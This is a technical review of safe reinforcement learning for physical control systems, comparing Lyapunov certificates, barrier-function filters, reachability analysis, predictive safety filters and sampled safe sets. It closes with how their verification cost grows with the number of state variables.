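In the idealised algorithm, the agent looks for the policy with the largest certified level set, meaning the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the check. Solving this problem exactly is intractable in general, and the solution would ignore performance. The practical version instead trains the policy to keep costs low, with a penalty wherever the decrease condition fails or is close to failing. It then runs the grid check on the trained policy and finds the largest c that passes. If the new policy's certified level set is too small, the agent can go back to the previous policy, so the system can stay safe even if training fails.

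To enlarge the region, the agent needs data about actions that the policy would not take. An exploratory action is safe if the upper bound on the next Lyapunov value is at most c. Suppose c = 1 and the current state has v = 0.6. An action with bounds of 0.7 and 0.95 on the next value is allowed, even though v will rise, because the system will still be inside the region and the current policy can bring it back. An action with bounds of 0.8 and 1.05 is not allowed, because the system might leave the region. The current policy serves as the backup policy of a safety filter. Perkins and Barto's agent had less freedom, since every action had to lower the Lyapunov value.

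The agent tries the safe state-action pair with the widest interval for the next Lyapunov value. It measures the result, updates the GP and repeats the process. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues consider only actions near the policy's own, because measurements of very different actions rarely help to enlarge the region.

The algorithm also needs a Lyapunov function to begin with. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good candidate. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the value function, the total future cost of following the policy. If each step costs r(x, π(x)), and this cost is positive everywhere except at the goal, then

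v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))),

and therefore v(f(x, π(x))) = v(x) − r(x, π(x)) < v(x). The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would make v rise at every step.

The derivation assumes that future costs are not discounted. With a discount factor γ below 1, the next value is (v(x) − r)/γ, which can be larger than v(x). For example, with γ = 0.99, v(x) = 10 and r = 0.05, the next value is 10.05. The pendulum experiment used a discounted value function computed from an approximate model, so it was only a candidate Lyapunov function. A poor candidate can leave the agent with a small region, but it does not make the method unsafe, because the grid check rejects level sets on which the candidate fails.

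### What the theorem promises

The main theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues gives three guarantees that jointly hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. The certified region always lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction, and no chosen experiment takes the system out of that region. After finitely many measurements, the agent can also safely try everything that an ideal learner could have certified with the same Lyapunov function and Lipschitz constants, if that learner knew the next Lyapunov values inside its safe set to within ε.

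The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent observes the full state. Measurements of the next state may be noisy, within limits, but the agent must know which state it is in to evaluate v(x), the policy and the GP.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A random gust of wind is not covered.
- The dynamics, the policy and v have known Lipschitz constants, and the model error g has an RKHS norm below a known bound.
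- The designer supplies v and an initial policy that brings the system back to the goal from some small region.
- The agent can reach any state in the certified region where it wants to take a measurement.
- The agent can solve the intractable policy problem exactly.

The last two assumptions matter more for exploration than for safety. The practical algorithm keeps the safety argument but no longer guarantees that the agent will explore everything reachable. The other assumptions are harder to relax. In particular, without the full state, the agent cannot tell which level set it is in or which grid point applies.

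Even when all of them hold, the choice of v limits the result, because the algorithm certifies only whole level sets of v. If the true region of attraction is long and narrow but the level sets are round, most of the true region stays uncertified no matter how much data the agent collects.

### The pendulum that never fell

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables. Because torque was limited, the pendulum was bound to fall once it leaned beyond a certain angle. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The prior model was linear, assumed too low a mass and ignored friction. The initial policy, computed from that model, applied too little torque and was safe only in a small region.

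After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy brought it upright much more effectively than the initial one.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, as in the quadrotor and Mars experiments, because they considered the theoretical value too conservative. They note that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states jointly. If the bound is wrong at even one point on the system's path, v may rise there and the system may leave the region. The theorem's joint guarantee therefore does not apply here, and the absence of falls is only a measured result on one simulated system.

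### A Lyapunov function as a budget

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to limit constraint costs in a constrained Markov decision process, where the system does not have to return to a goal state. Each state x has a constraint cost d(x), and the expected total per episode must not exceed d₀. A common approach adds the constraint cost to the main objective with an adjustable weight. This can produce a safe policy once the weight has settled, but the policies used during training may violate the limit.

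Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already satisfies the limit. Their Lyapunov function L is non-negative, is zero when the episode ends, and is at most d₀ at the starting state. In every other state, it satisfies

d(x) + E[L(x')] ≤ L(x),

where E[L(x')] is the expected value of L at the next state under the baseline policy. L(x) works like a budget that must cover the cost of the current state and, on average, the budget of the next one. Unlike v, it can stay constant where the cost is zero, and in a random environment it can even rise on an unlucky step.

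Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also respects the limit, so a condition on each state can replace the condition on the whole episode. Applying the inequality at each state in turn, from the start of the episode to the end, shows that L at the start is at least the expected total cost. Since L at the start is at most d₀, the expected total cost is also at most d₀.

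The simplest valid L is the baseline's own expected future cost. It leaves no room for a policy that takes more risk than the baseline at any point, even if the baseline is far below the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to the cost of each state and make the total as large as the limit permits. The exact solution puts the whole allowance on the state that the baseline visits least. Their learning algorithms spread it evenly instead:

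ε = (d₀ − expected cost of the baseline) / (expected length of an episode).

If the limit is 5, the baseline's cost is 2 and an episode lasts 60 steps on average, then ε = 0.05. In each state, the new policy may raise the expected L of the next state by up to 0.05 over the baseline. Suppose the baseline always takes a detour to a state with L = 1.0, while a shortcut leads to a state with L = 1.2. The new policy can take the shortcut a quarter of the time. This policy then becomes the next baseline, and the algorithm recalculates L and ε.

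For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence respects the limit if the first one does, and that the main objective never gets worse. They do not guarantee that the sequence ends at the best safe policy.

This guarantee holds on average over episodes. If the designer adds a state variable recording whether a failure has already happened, the method can also limit the probability of failure in each episode, but this is still weaker than a guarantee over the whole of training.

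### From a known map to neural networks

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid (625 states). The agent has to reach a destination quickly, and each time it enters an obstacle square it incurs a constraint cost of 1. One move in twenty goes in a random direction. When the algorithms were given the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration kept the constraint cost within the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. The weighted-penalty method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common, and several more conservative methods stayed safe but barely improved on the baseline.

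Safe policy iteration was also faster than solving the constrained problem exactly. On a larger 60-by-60 grid, the exact solution took more than 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (60 rounds of about 25 seconds each), though it did not guarantee the best policy.

In a second set of experiments, the agents did not know the transition probabilities and used neural networks to estimate costs. Some received their grid position as input, and others received a colour image of the entire map, which they processed with a convolutional network. Both kinds learned to reach the destination, and once an agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

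The image results do not show that the guarantee extends to cameras. Each image shows the whole map from above, and nothing in the environment has a velocity, so a single image reveals the full state and the agent only has to learn to read it. The experiments also started from randomised baseline policies, although the proof requires an initial policy that respects the limit.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee in several ways. The allowance depends on an estimate of the baseline's cost. If the true cost in the earlier example is 4 but the network estimates 2, the algorithm still sets ε to 0.05. Over 60 steps, this adds 3 to the true cost of 4, so the new policy's expected cost may reach 7, although the limit is 5. The inequality must also hold in every state, but the algorithm solves it only for states sampled from past experience. Another network then learns to imitate those solutions,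 and its actions may not satisfy the inequality exactly even at the sampled states. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound the model's error and the changes between grid points, whereas Chow and colleagues assume that the networks' errors are small.

In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extend the method to continuous actions such as motor torques. A continuous state space has infinitely many inequalities to satisfy, so they replace them with linear approximations around the current policy. One version adjusts the policy's parameters until they satisfy the approximate constraints, and another adds a final layer to the network that corrects each action. They say both versions keep every intermediate policy safe, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". They report a better balance between performance and constraint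 costs than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks and in indoor navigation, including on a real Fetch robot. They note that the 2018 proofs apply to finite, known problems and that the evidence for large or unknown ones is experimental.

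## How do barrier functions, reachability and stored safe trajectories protect a learner?

A Lyapunov function proves more than many tasks need. A car in traffic has no goal state to return to and only has to avoid collisions, so its certificate only has to show that it stays within a safe set, where it can move freely. The four main methods for providing this protection differ mostly in where the safe set comes from. With a barrier function, the designer usually supplies it. Reachability analysis computes it in advance. Predictive methods search at every step for a way back to a small known safe region. Sampled safe sets consist of states from which the agent has already completed the task.

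### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and each step must satisfy

h(x') ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. If h(x) is non-negative, so is the right-hand side, and therefore so is h(x'). The safe set is then forward invariant.

The constant α is the share of the remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step. In the braking system x' = 1.2x + u, with h(x) = 5 − |x|, the margin at x = 4 is 1. With α = 1, the agent may use all of it, so u can be at most 0.2, as before. With α = 0.2, it must keep a margin of at least 0.8, so the next state can be at most 4.2 and u at most −0.6. A smaller α makes the agent slow down earlier and leaves more room for error.

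The safety filter looks for the smallest correction a to add to the agent's proposal u_RL so that the sum satisfies this condition. If the agent proposes u = 1 in the example with α = 0.2, the correction is −1.6. For a robot with several motors, finding the smallest correction requires solving an optimisation problem, which a computer can do at every time step if the next state is linear in the action and h is linear in the state.

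Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined this filter with a GP and with standard algorithms that learn a policy without a model. They write the dynamics as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where f and g form a rough known model and d is its error, which the GP learns. With h(x) = pᵀx + q, the filter minimises ‖a‖ + Kε subject to the motor limits and

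h(f(x) + g(x)(u_RL + a) + μ(x)) − k|p|ᵀσ(x) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) − ε.

Here μ and σ are the GP's prediction and uncertainty, and k corresponds to β in the earlier sections. Suppose the GP predicts an extra push of 0.1 on the braking system at x = 4, with kσ = 0.2. The worst-case next state is then 4.8 + u + 0.3, and keeping it at or below 4.2 requires u ≤ −0.9.

If kσ were 0.4, the filter would need u ≤ −1.1, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The slack ε relaxes the condition in such cases. Its weight K is very large (10¹², for example), so the filter uses slack only when no available action meets the condition. Here it would brake fully and set ε = 0.1.

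Cheng and colleagues prove that the system then stays in the slightly larger set where h(x) ≥ −ε/α, as long as no state in that set needs more slack than ε. The braking system does not meet this condition. Beyond 5, it drifts outwards even under full braking, so the slack it needs keeps growing.

A filter can also slow learning. If the agent proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the learning algorithm may keep refining a proposal that the car never carried out. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to reproduce past corrections and add its output to each new proposal, so that learning continues from the actions the system took. The filter still checks the sum, so errors in this network can hurt performance but not safety.

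They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian (57°) of upright. The rough model overstated both the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during learning, whereas the same two learning algorithms without it violated the limit severely. Under the first policy, the pendulum hovered at the edge of the region because the filter did only the minimum needed. By the last policy, the filter no longer had to intervene.

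In a second test, the agent drove the fourth of five simulated cars and had to keep a gap of at least 2 metres. Almost all trials without the filter ended in collisions, even late in training. The filtered trials had no violations, although one of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy.

The theory behind these results has two gaps. Cheng and colleagues equate k = 2 with 95% confidence, which, like β = 2 in the earlier experiments, does not cover a whole run. They also assume the designer already has a valid safe set, which they acknowledge is difficult to compute. With h(x) = 8 − |x|, based only on the failure limit, the filter would let the braking system drift past 5 and later need more braking than is available.

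### Reachability

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from the failure set and the dynamics. Let l(x) be the current safety margin, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The reachability value V(x), the smallest margin the system will meet from x under the safest actions, satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The smallest margin is the lower of the current margin and the smallest future margin. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

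To find V, a computer starts with V = l and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, extending the lookahead by one step each time. In the braking example, l(x) = 8 − |x|. At x = 6, the estimate starts at 2 and falls to 1.8, 1.56, 1.27, 0.93, 0.51 and 0.01. In the seventh round it becomes −0.58, and the state drops out of the safe set. At x = 5, the agent can hold its position, so the value stays at 3. The computation finds the limit of 5, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

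When the dynamics are uncertain, the analysis treats the unknown part as an opponent. The disturbance d may take any value within a bound, and the equation becomes

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Fisac and Akametalu, building on a 2014 paper from their group, use the continuous-time version of this game, which leads to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs differential equation. They solve this equation on a grid of states. The learning agent acts freely while V(x) is positive, and the safety controller takes over with the safest action when V(x) reaches 0.

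This rule works because a continuous path cannot leave the safe set without touching its boundary. A system that moves in discrete steps can jump across the boundary, as the braking system does when it goes from 4 to 5.8, so its filter has to check the next state.

At the boundary, any action that keeps V from falling would be enough. Fisac and Akametalu choose the safest one because it should raise V the most, which helps if the model is wrong.

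The GP's 95% interval for the force missing from the model bounds the disturbance at each grid point, and the computer recalculates V as new data arrive. A GP fitted to only a few early measurements can give an interval that is too narrow, which makes the safe set too large.

Fisac and Akametalu therefore add a second check, based on a property of V. For any c ≥ 0, the set of states with V(x) ≥ c is forward invariant under the safest actions if the disturbance bound is correct along the set's edge. So even if the bound is wrong near the floor, the controller can keep a quadrotor above a higher surface where the bound is correct.

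Ideally, the system would track the probability that such a surface exists between its current state and the boundary. That requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so in the experiments the system checked the bound only at its current state, against the latest measurements. If confidence in the bound fell below a threshold, the safety controller took over, even when the state was well inside the computed safe set. This local check does not guarantee safety for the whole run, and Fisac and Akametalu describe it as a useful heuristic.

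Three tests used real quadrotors. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured the full state. The floor was at 0 metres and the ceiling at 2.8 metres.

1. In the first test, all the controller's weights started at zero, so the quadrotor went straight into free fall. The safety controller caught it above the floor with full thrust and kept intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the agent rarely saw the results of its own commands. After about 40 seconds, the agent could climb on its own, and after about 60 it roughly followed the required path.
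2. In the second test, the GP updated the disturbance bound during flight. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The local check noticed the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the ground. An update with 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set, and the check did not have to intervene again.
3. In the third test, a fan on the floor began to blow at the quadrotor after about 45 seconds, a disturbance that the model did not include. With the local check, the quadrotor retreated and avoided the affected area. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly.

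The quadrotor without the local check also had a computed safe set and a safety controller, but the fan made its disturbance bound wrong.

### Planning a way back

Finding V over the whole state space takes a lot of computation, and the agent visits only a small part of that space. Predictive methods need only a small safe region and a backup policy that keeps the system safe there. At each time step, they allow an action only if they can find a short plan that leads back to this region afterward.

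Suppose the designer of the braking system knows only that the interval from −1 to 1 is safe. Full braking can bring the system back to this interval within four steps from as far out as 3.07, and within 20 steps from 4.90. A filter that plans far enough ahead therefore allows almost all of the largest safe set, which ends at 5, without computing that set.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, developed a version for dynamics that a GP learns. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, works as follows:

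1. From the current state, look for a plan of T steps. Every state the plan might lead to must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must be in the safe region.
2. If such a plan exists, carry out its first step, and plan again from the new state.
3. If no new plan exists, carry out the next step of the old plan. If the old plan runs out, the system has reached the safe region, and the backup policy takes over.

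The system therefore always has either a plan to follow or a backup policy to apply. The proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the model error. The guarantee holds jointly over all time steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

The difficult part is predicting every state a plan might lead to. After one step, the GP gives a range of possible states, and the prediction for the second step has to start from that whole range. Koller and colleagues enclose the range at each step in an ellipsoid large enough to cover the GP's uncertainty and their approximation errors.

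These ranges can grow quickly. If the braking system's next state is uncertain by ±0.1, an uncertainty of ±w grows to ±(1.2w + 0.1) at each step. It reaches ±0.99 after six steps and ±1.29 after seven, so no seven-step plan is guaranteed to end between −1 and 1.

Plans that include corrections avoid this growth. If the agent adds 0.7 units of braking for every unit the system overshoots the prediction, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.5, and the uncertainty never exceeds ±0.2. The plan must keep 0.14 units of braking in reserve for these corrections.

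Koller and colleagues tested plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum and measured how much the agent learned about the dynamics. With one step, the agent could barely leave the safe region. Four steps worked best. With five, the predicted range was often too wide for the agent to explore, at least until it had collected more data. As in the earlier GP experiments, they set the multiplier β to 2 instead of the value the theorem requires.

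SafeMPC plans the agent's actions itself. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turns this idea into a predictive safety filter that works with any learning algorithm. The filter searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the action the agent proposes. If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

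They argue that error bounds based on Lipschitz constants, like those in SafeMPC, can become prohibitively large. Their filter plans with a single predicted path and tightens the constraints a little more at each step along it. The proof assumes that some controller could steer the system back towards this path after a disturbance, but the filter never has to compute that controller. The plan must also stay where the model is sufficiently accurate.

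With Wabersich and Zeilinger's settings, the limits are 2% tighter after one step and about 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. For any such tightening, the theorem guarantees that the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem does not give a threshold for that error, and Wabersich and Zeilinger tuned the tightening on random simulations.

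In their experiment, an agent learned to swing up a simulated pendulum without going more than 5° past upright. The known safe region was near the bottom, where the pendulum can hang with the motor off, so the filter always needed a plan for swinging back down. The agent learned the task in eight episodes, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking the limits, while the same learning policy broke them when run without a filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

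A small model error can still leave the system in a state from which the filter finds no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. Its solutions steer the system back towards the states where the original filter works. They proved that this second problem defines a barrier function, although the method still needs another barrier function for the region where each plan ends. They tested the method on numerical examples.

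### Safe sets made of past successes

Predictive methods still need a safe region to return to. If the agent repeats the same task, it can build this region from its own successful runs. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) defines the sampled safe set as all states the system visited in runs that reached the goal. Each stored state is safe because the agent has a record of the actions that led from there to the goal.

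On the next run, the agent plans a few steps ahead and must end each plan at a stored state. From there it could always repeat the recorded actions, so a safe plan exists at every step. The agent picks the allowed plan with the lowest total cost, including the recorded cost from the stored state to the goal. The total cost of a new run is never higher than that of the previous one, because the agent can always repeat the previous run.

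Rosolia and Borrelli demonstrated this on a simulated car, described by three state variables, that had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run, which they computed by brute force, took 39 steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, and they used a separate optimiser to confirm that 16 steps was at least locally optimal.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and have no noise. A set of separate points is also hard to plan with. Suppose the braking system travels from 4 to 0 under full braking, with a gentler last step. The stored states are 4, 3.8, 3.56, 3.27 and so on. The state 3.9 is just as safe, but it is not in the set.

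For linear systems with convex constraints, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) fills these gaps with the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of stored states. In the example, 3.9 is halfway between 4 and 3.8. Averaging the two recorded actions gives u = −1, which leads to 3.68, halfway between the next two stored states, 3.8 and 3.56. The same holds for any weighted average, so the hull is forward invariant if the agent averages the recorded actions with the same weights.

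The argument can fail for other systems. If one run passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the average of the two may go through it. *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (2019) extends the method to some nonlinear systems. Even a linear system may not follow the recorded path again if there are disturbances. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) therefore builds the hull from all the states the disturbances could have produced, not only those the system visited.

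*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption of a known model and therefore loses the proof. It trains five neural networks to model the dynamics, starting from successful but inefficient demonstrations. It uses a simple form of kernel density estimation to define the safe set as every state within a chosen distance of a stored one. The agent simulates each plan several times and rejects it if any simulation ends outside the safe set or if more than a chosen share of the simulations break the constraints.

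In four simulated navigation tasks with four state variables, SAVED never violated a constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues also used it on a real surgical robot to speed up one arm's part in tying a knot. The arm had to stay within 1 centimetre of the demonstrated paths. SAVED succeeded in more than 75% of the first 50 training runs, with occasional violations, while two standard learning methods succeeded in less than 5%. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging about 22 steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

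The method is unsafe if the chosen distance is too large. For example, if the braking system has visited 4.9 and the distance is 0.2, the safe set includes 5.1, from which failure is inevitable. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the distance for each task and left safety guarantees to future work. They considered the density estimate reasonable because their tasks had fewer than 17 state variables. The estimate also relies on nearby states behaving alike, which is not true of nearby camera images.

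### What each method needs

All of these methods need to know the current state, with the partial exception of *RLO-MPC* (2021). Its controller works from sensor outputs but builds a convex safe set from the states of a linear model, so it still needs a reliable link between the sensors and the state.

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbance bound | Initial safe set | Backup policy | Measured state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
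| Barrier filter (Cheng and colleagues) | Rough model, linear in the action; a GP learns the error | GP interval | Complete set from the designer | None; the filter computes each correction | Full |
| Reachability (Fisac and Akametalu) | Approximate model; a GP learns the missing force | Cautious guess, then GP interval | None; computed on a grid | Safest action, computed with V | Full, from motion capture |
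| SafeMPC (Koller and colleagues) | Approximate model; a GP learns the error | GP interval, with a known RKHS norm bound | Small region | Last valid plan, then a controller for the region | Full |
| Predictive filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | Model learned from data | Error bound at a chosen probability | Small region | Last valid plan, then a controller for the region | Full |
| Sampled safe set (Rosolia and Borrelli) | Exactly known, no noise | None; assumes no disturbance | One successful run | Recorded actions | Full |
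| SAVED (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | Learned by neural networks | None; relies on simulated outcomes | Successful demonstrations | None with a proof | Full |

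## How fast does the cost of a certificate grow with the number of state variables?

Most of the systems in the previous sections had between two and four state variables. A quadrotor in free flight has twelve: three for position, three for orientation, and a speed for each of the six. Going from two variables to twelve means that the designer has to check the certificate's condition over a much larger space of states, and the agent has to collect enough data to know the dynamics throughout that space. With a perfect model, the agent would not need to collect this data, but the designer would still have to check the condition.

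### Checking every state

A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10⁴ points for two state variables, 10⁸ for four and 10²⁴ for twelve. A computer that checks a billion points per second would finish the four-variable grid in a tenth of a second and the twelve-variable grid in about 32 million years.

Even this understates the growth, because the diagonal of a grid cell gets longer with every added axis, so states can be further from the nearest grid point. To keep every state as close to a grid point in twelve dimensions as in two, the designer needs 245 points per axis, or about 5 × 10²⁸ in total. A coarser grid needs a larger margin in the decrease condition, so the check may reject a valid certificate.

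SafeOpt has the same problem with the number of settings it tunes. The quadrotor's 10,000 gain pairs come from 100 values for each gain, and at that resolution four gains would need a list of 100 million combinations. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed a version of LoSBO that does not need such a list, for problems with a moderately large number of settings.

Reachability analysis also has to store a value at every grid point and update every value repeatedly. With six state variables and 100 points per axis, one copy of the values takes 4 terabytes at four bytes each. This is consistent with the limit of about six variables that Hsu and colleagues give for the standard method.

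Sum-of-squares programming, one of two older techniques that avoid the grid, looks for a polynomial certificate. It proves that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it cannot be negative. For an expression of degree 6, the computer has to find a matrix with 10 rows for two variables and 455 for twelve. The matrix grows far more slowly than a grid as variables are added, but it also grows with the degree. At degree 12, twelve variables need 18,564 rows.

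Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the technique generally works only if the dynamics and the certificate are both polynomials. A pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, so the designer would first have to approximate or rewrite them. Even a small polynomial system can need a certificate of high degree. One of the paper's two-variable test systems reportedly has no such barrier function below degree 6.

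Satisfiability solvers accept a wider range of functions. They search for a state that violates the certificate's condition or try to prove that none exists. When the certificate is a neural network, they become slow even with few state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that dReal, a widely used solver, took from 2 minutes to 11 hours on systems with two state variables. It returned no answer on a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), which has four.

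Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, note that constructing Lyapunov and barrier functions is NP-hard in general. There is therefore probably no algorithm that is fast for all systems, though a better algorithm may do well on particular ones.

### Collecting enough data

A measurement reduces a GP's uncertainty mainly at states and actions within roughly one length-scale. If each input spans five length-scales, there are 25 neighbourhoods to visit with two inputs, 625 with four, and 244 million with twelve. A robot that took 100 measurements per second, each in a new neighbourhood, would need 28 days to visit all 244 million.

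The information gain γ from the SafeOpt section captures this growth more precisely. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues derived growth rates for the common kernels in 2010, and later work tightened the rate for the Matérn kernel, which suits rougher functions than the bell-shaped kernel does. For n measurements and d inputs, γ grows in proportion to

- d log n for a linear kernel, which can only represent linear functions;
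- (log n)^(d+1) for the bell-shaped kernel;
- n^(d/(2ν+d)), times a logarithmic factor, for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν.

These rates affect the theorems in two ways. First, β grows with the square root of γ, which makes the agent more cautious but no less safe.

Second, the guarantee that the agent eventually explores everything reachable can be lost. In SafeOpt and in the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, this guarantee holds once n/(β²γ) exceeds a value that depends on the accuracy ε and the size of the reachable set. Since β² grows like γ, n has to grow faster than γ². For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, a common choice, this happens only with four or fewer inputs. A model of the dynamics takes both state and action as inputs, so the guarantee can apply to a pendulum with one motor, which has three inputs, but not to a cart-pole, which has five.

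With the bell-shaped kernel, n always exceeds γ² eventually, but it may have to become extremely large first. The table shows only the trend because it ignores constants and, for the Matérn kernel, the logarithmic factor. The values of β use B = 10, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, as before.

| Inputs | γ after 10,000 measurements (Matérn, ν = 5/2) | Resulting β | Measurements until n overtakes γ² (bell-shaped) |
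|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 60 | 21 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 12 | 670 | 47 | 4 × 10⁵⁴ |

These are worst-case rates. Fiedler and colleagues recommend computing β from the agent's actual measurements instead of the largest possible γ. This gives tighter bounds when the measurements are close together, but an agent that has to explore a large space must spread them out.

Computing time also limits how many measurements a GP can use. Exact predictions require inverting a matrix with one row and one column per measurement, or equivalent work, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. An ordinary computer can handle the matrix for 10,000 measurements, which has 100 million entries, but one measurement in each of the 244 million neighbourhoods would produce a matrix with 6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Approximate GPs are much faster, but the formula for β applies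 to exact predictions, so a proof using them would also have to bound the approximation error.

### Searching for violations instead of covering the space

Neural networks can represent certificates in many dimensions without a grid. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network as a Lyapunov function, whose level sets can adapt to the shape of the true region of attraction. They still checked the function on a grid, and their problems had only two dimensions.

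Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, replaced the grid with an adversarial search in an algorithm called CRABS. Their formula for the barrier function h ensures that it is always positive at the starting state and negative at every failure state, so training only has to achieve the third requirement, forward invariance. CRABS repeatedly searches the current safe set for states from which the policy might leave it, and adjusts the network to remove these violations. It moves many candidate states by noisy gradient steps, so that they do not all end up at the same violation.

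The agent starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward. In each round, it explores inside the certified set, with the certified policy as its backup. It then updates its model of the dynamics, retrains the barrier function and improves the policy.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. Three of the tasks rewarded the agent for going close to the safety limit, for example by tilting a pole as far as it could while still holding it. Over four runs per task, CRABS had no safety violations during training. The four methods they compared it with had many, including at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the simple pendulum. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, although a learning algorithm with no safety mechanism earned more on the two cart-pole tasks.

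Another experiment replaced the learned barrier function with a hand-designed set of states that contained no failures but was not necessarily forward invariant. That version had many safety violations and received little reward.

Without the grid, the method no longer proves safety, because its search may miss a violation. The argument for safety also assumes a calibrated model, one whose predicted range always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma call obtaining such a model an open challenge and approximate it with the predictions of several neural networks. If all the networks are wrong in the same direction, the true next state lies outside their range. The zero violations are therefore a measured result, which is the lowest grade of guarantee. Luo and Ma kept to small systems because an accurate model of a larger one would need much more data.

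Other methods also train a barrier function together with the policy. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove in *NLBAC* that, under idealised conditions, the set of safe states expands with each policy update. Their practical algorithm approximates the policy, the barrier function and the dynamics with neural networks, and they evaluate it by how much it reduces violations.

### Proving that a learned certificate is valid

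A neural-network verifier can supply the missing check after training. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a leading verifier works. Given a box of states and a function that must be positive throughout it, the verifier takes three steps:

1. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds one, the certificate is invalid.
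2. It computes a linear function that lies below the original function everywhere in the box. The lowest value of a linear function is always at a corner of the box, so it is easy to find. If this value is positive, the condition holds in the whole box.
3. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on the parts, where a linear function fits more closely.

In the braking system, with the policy that brakes towards 0 and v(x) = |x|, v falls by 1 − 0.2x in one step from any x between 0.84 and 4.9. This decrease is already linear in x, and its lowest value is 0.02, at x = 4.9, so one calculation proves the condition for the whole interval. A grid would have needed many points and a margin to cover the states between them.

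For more complicated functions, the verifier uses small boxes only where the condition comes close to failing. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier may still run out of time and return "unknown", which neither proves nor disproves the certificate.

Vertovec and colleagues verified neural barrier functions for six systems with two to four state variables, using linear bounds on triangular regions and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Their method was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems where dReal finished, even on an old consumer graphics card. The hardest of the six systems required 36 minutes and more than three million regions.

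The Zubov-sampling paper shows how quickly this advantage runs out. It trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and used the strongest check that was feasible for each system:

| State variables | System | Strongest successful check | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum and three others | Formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| 4 | Cart-pole | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| 6 | Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Formal proof of forward invariance only | 58 hours |
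| 12 | Quadrotor in three dimensions | More than a million simulated trajectories | No formal proof |

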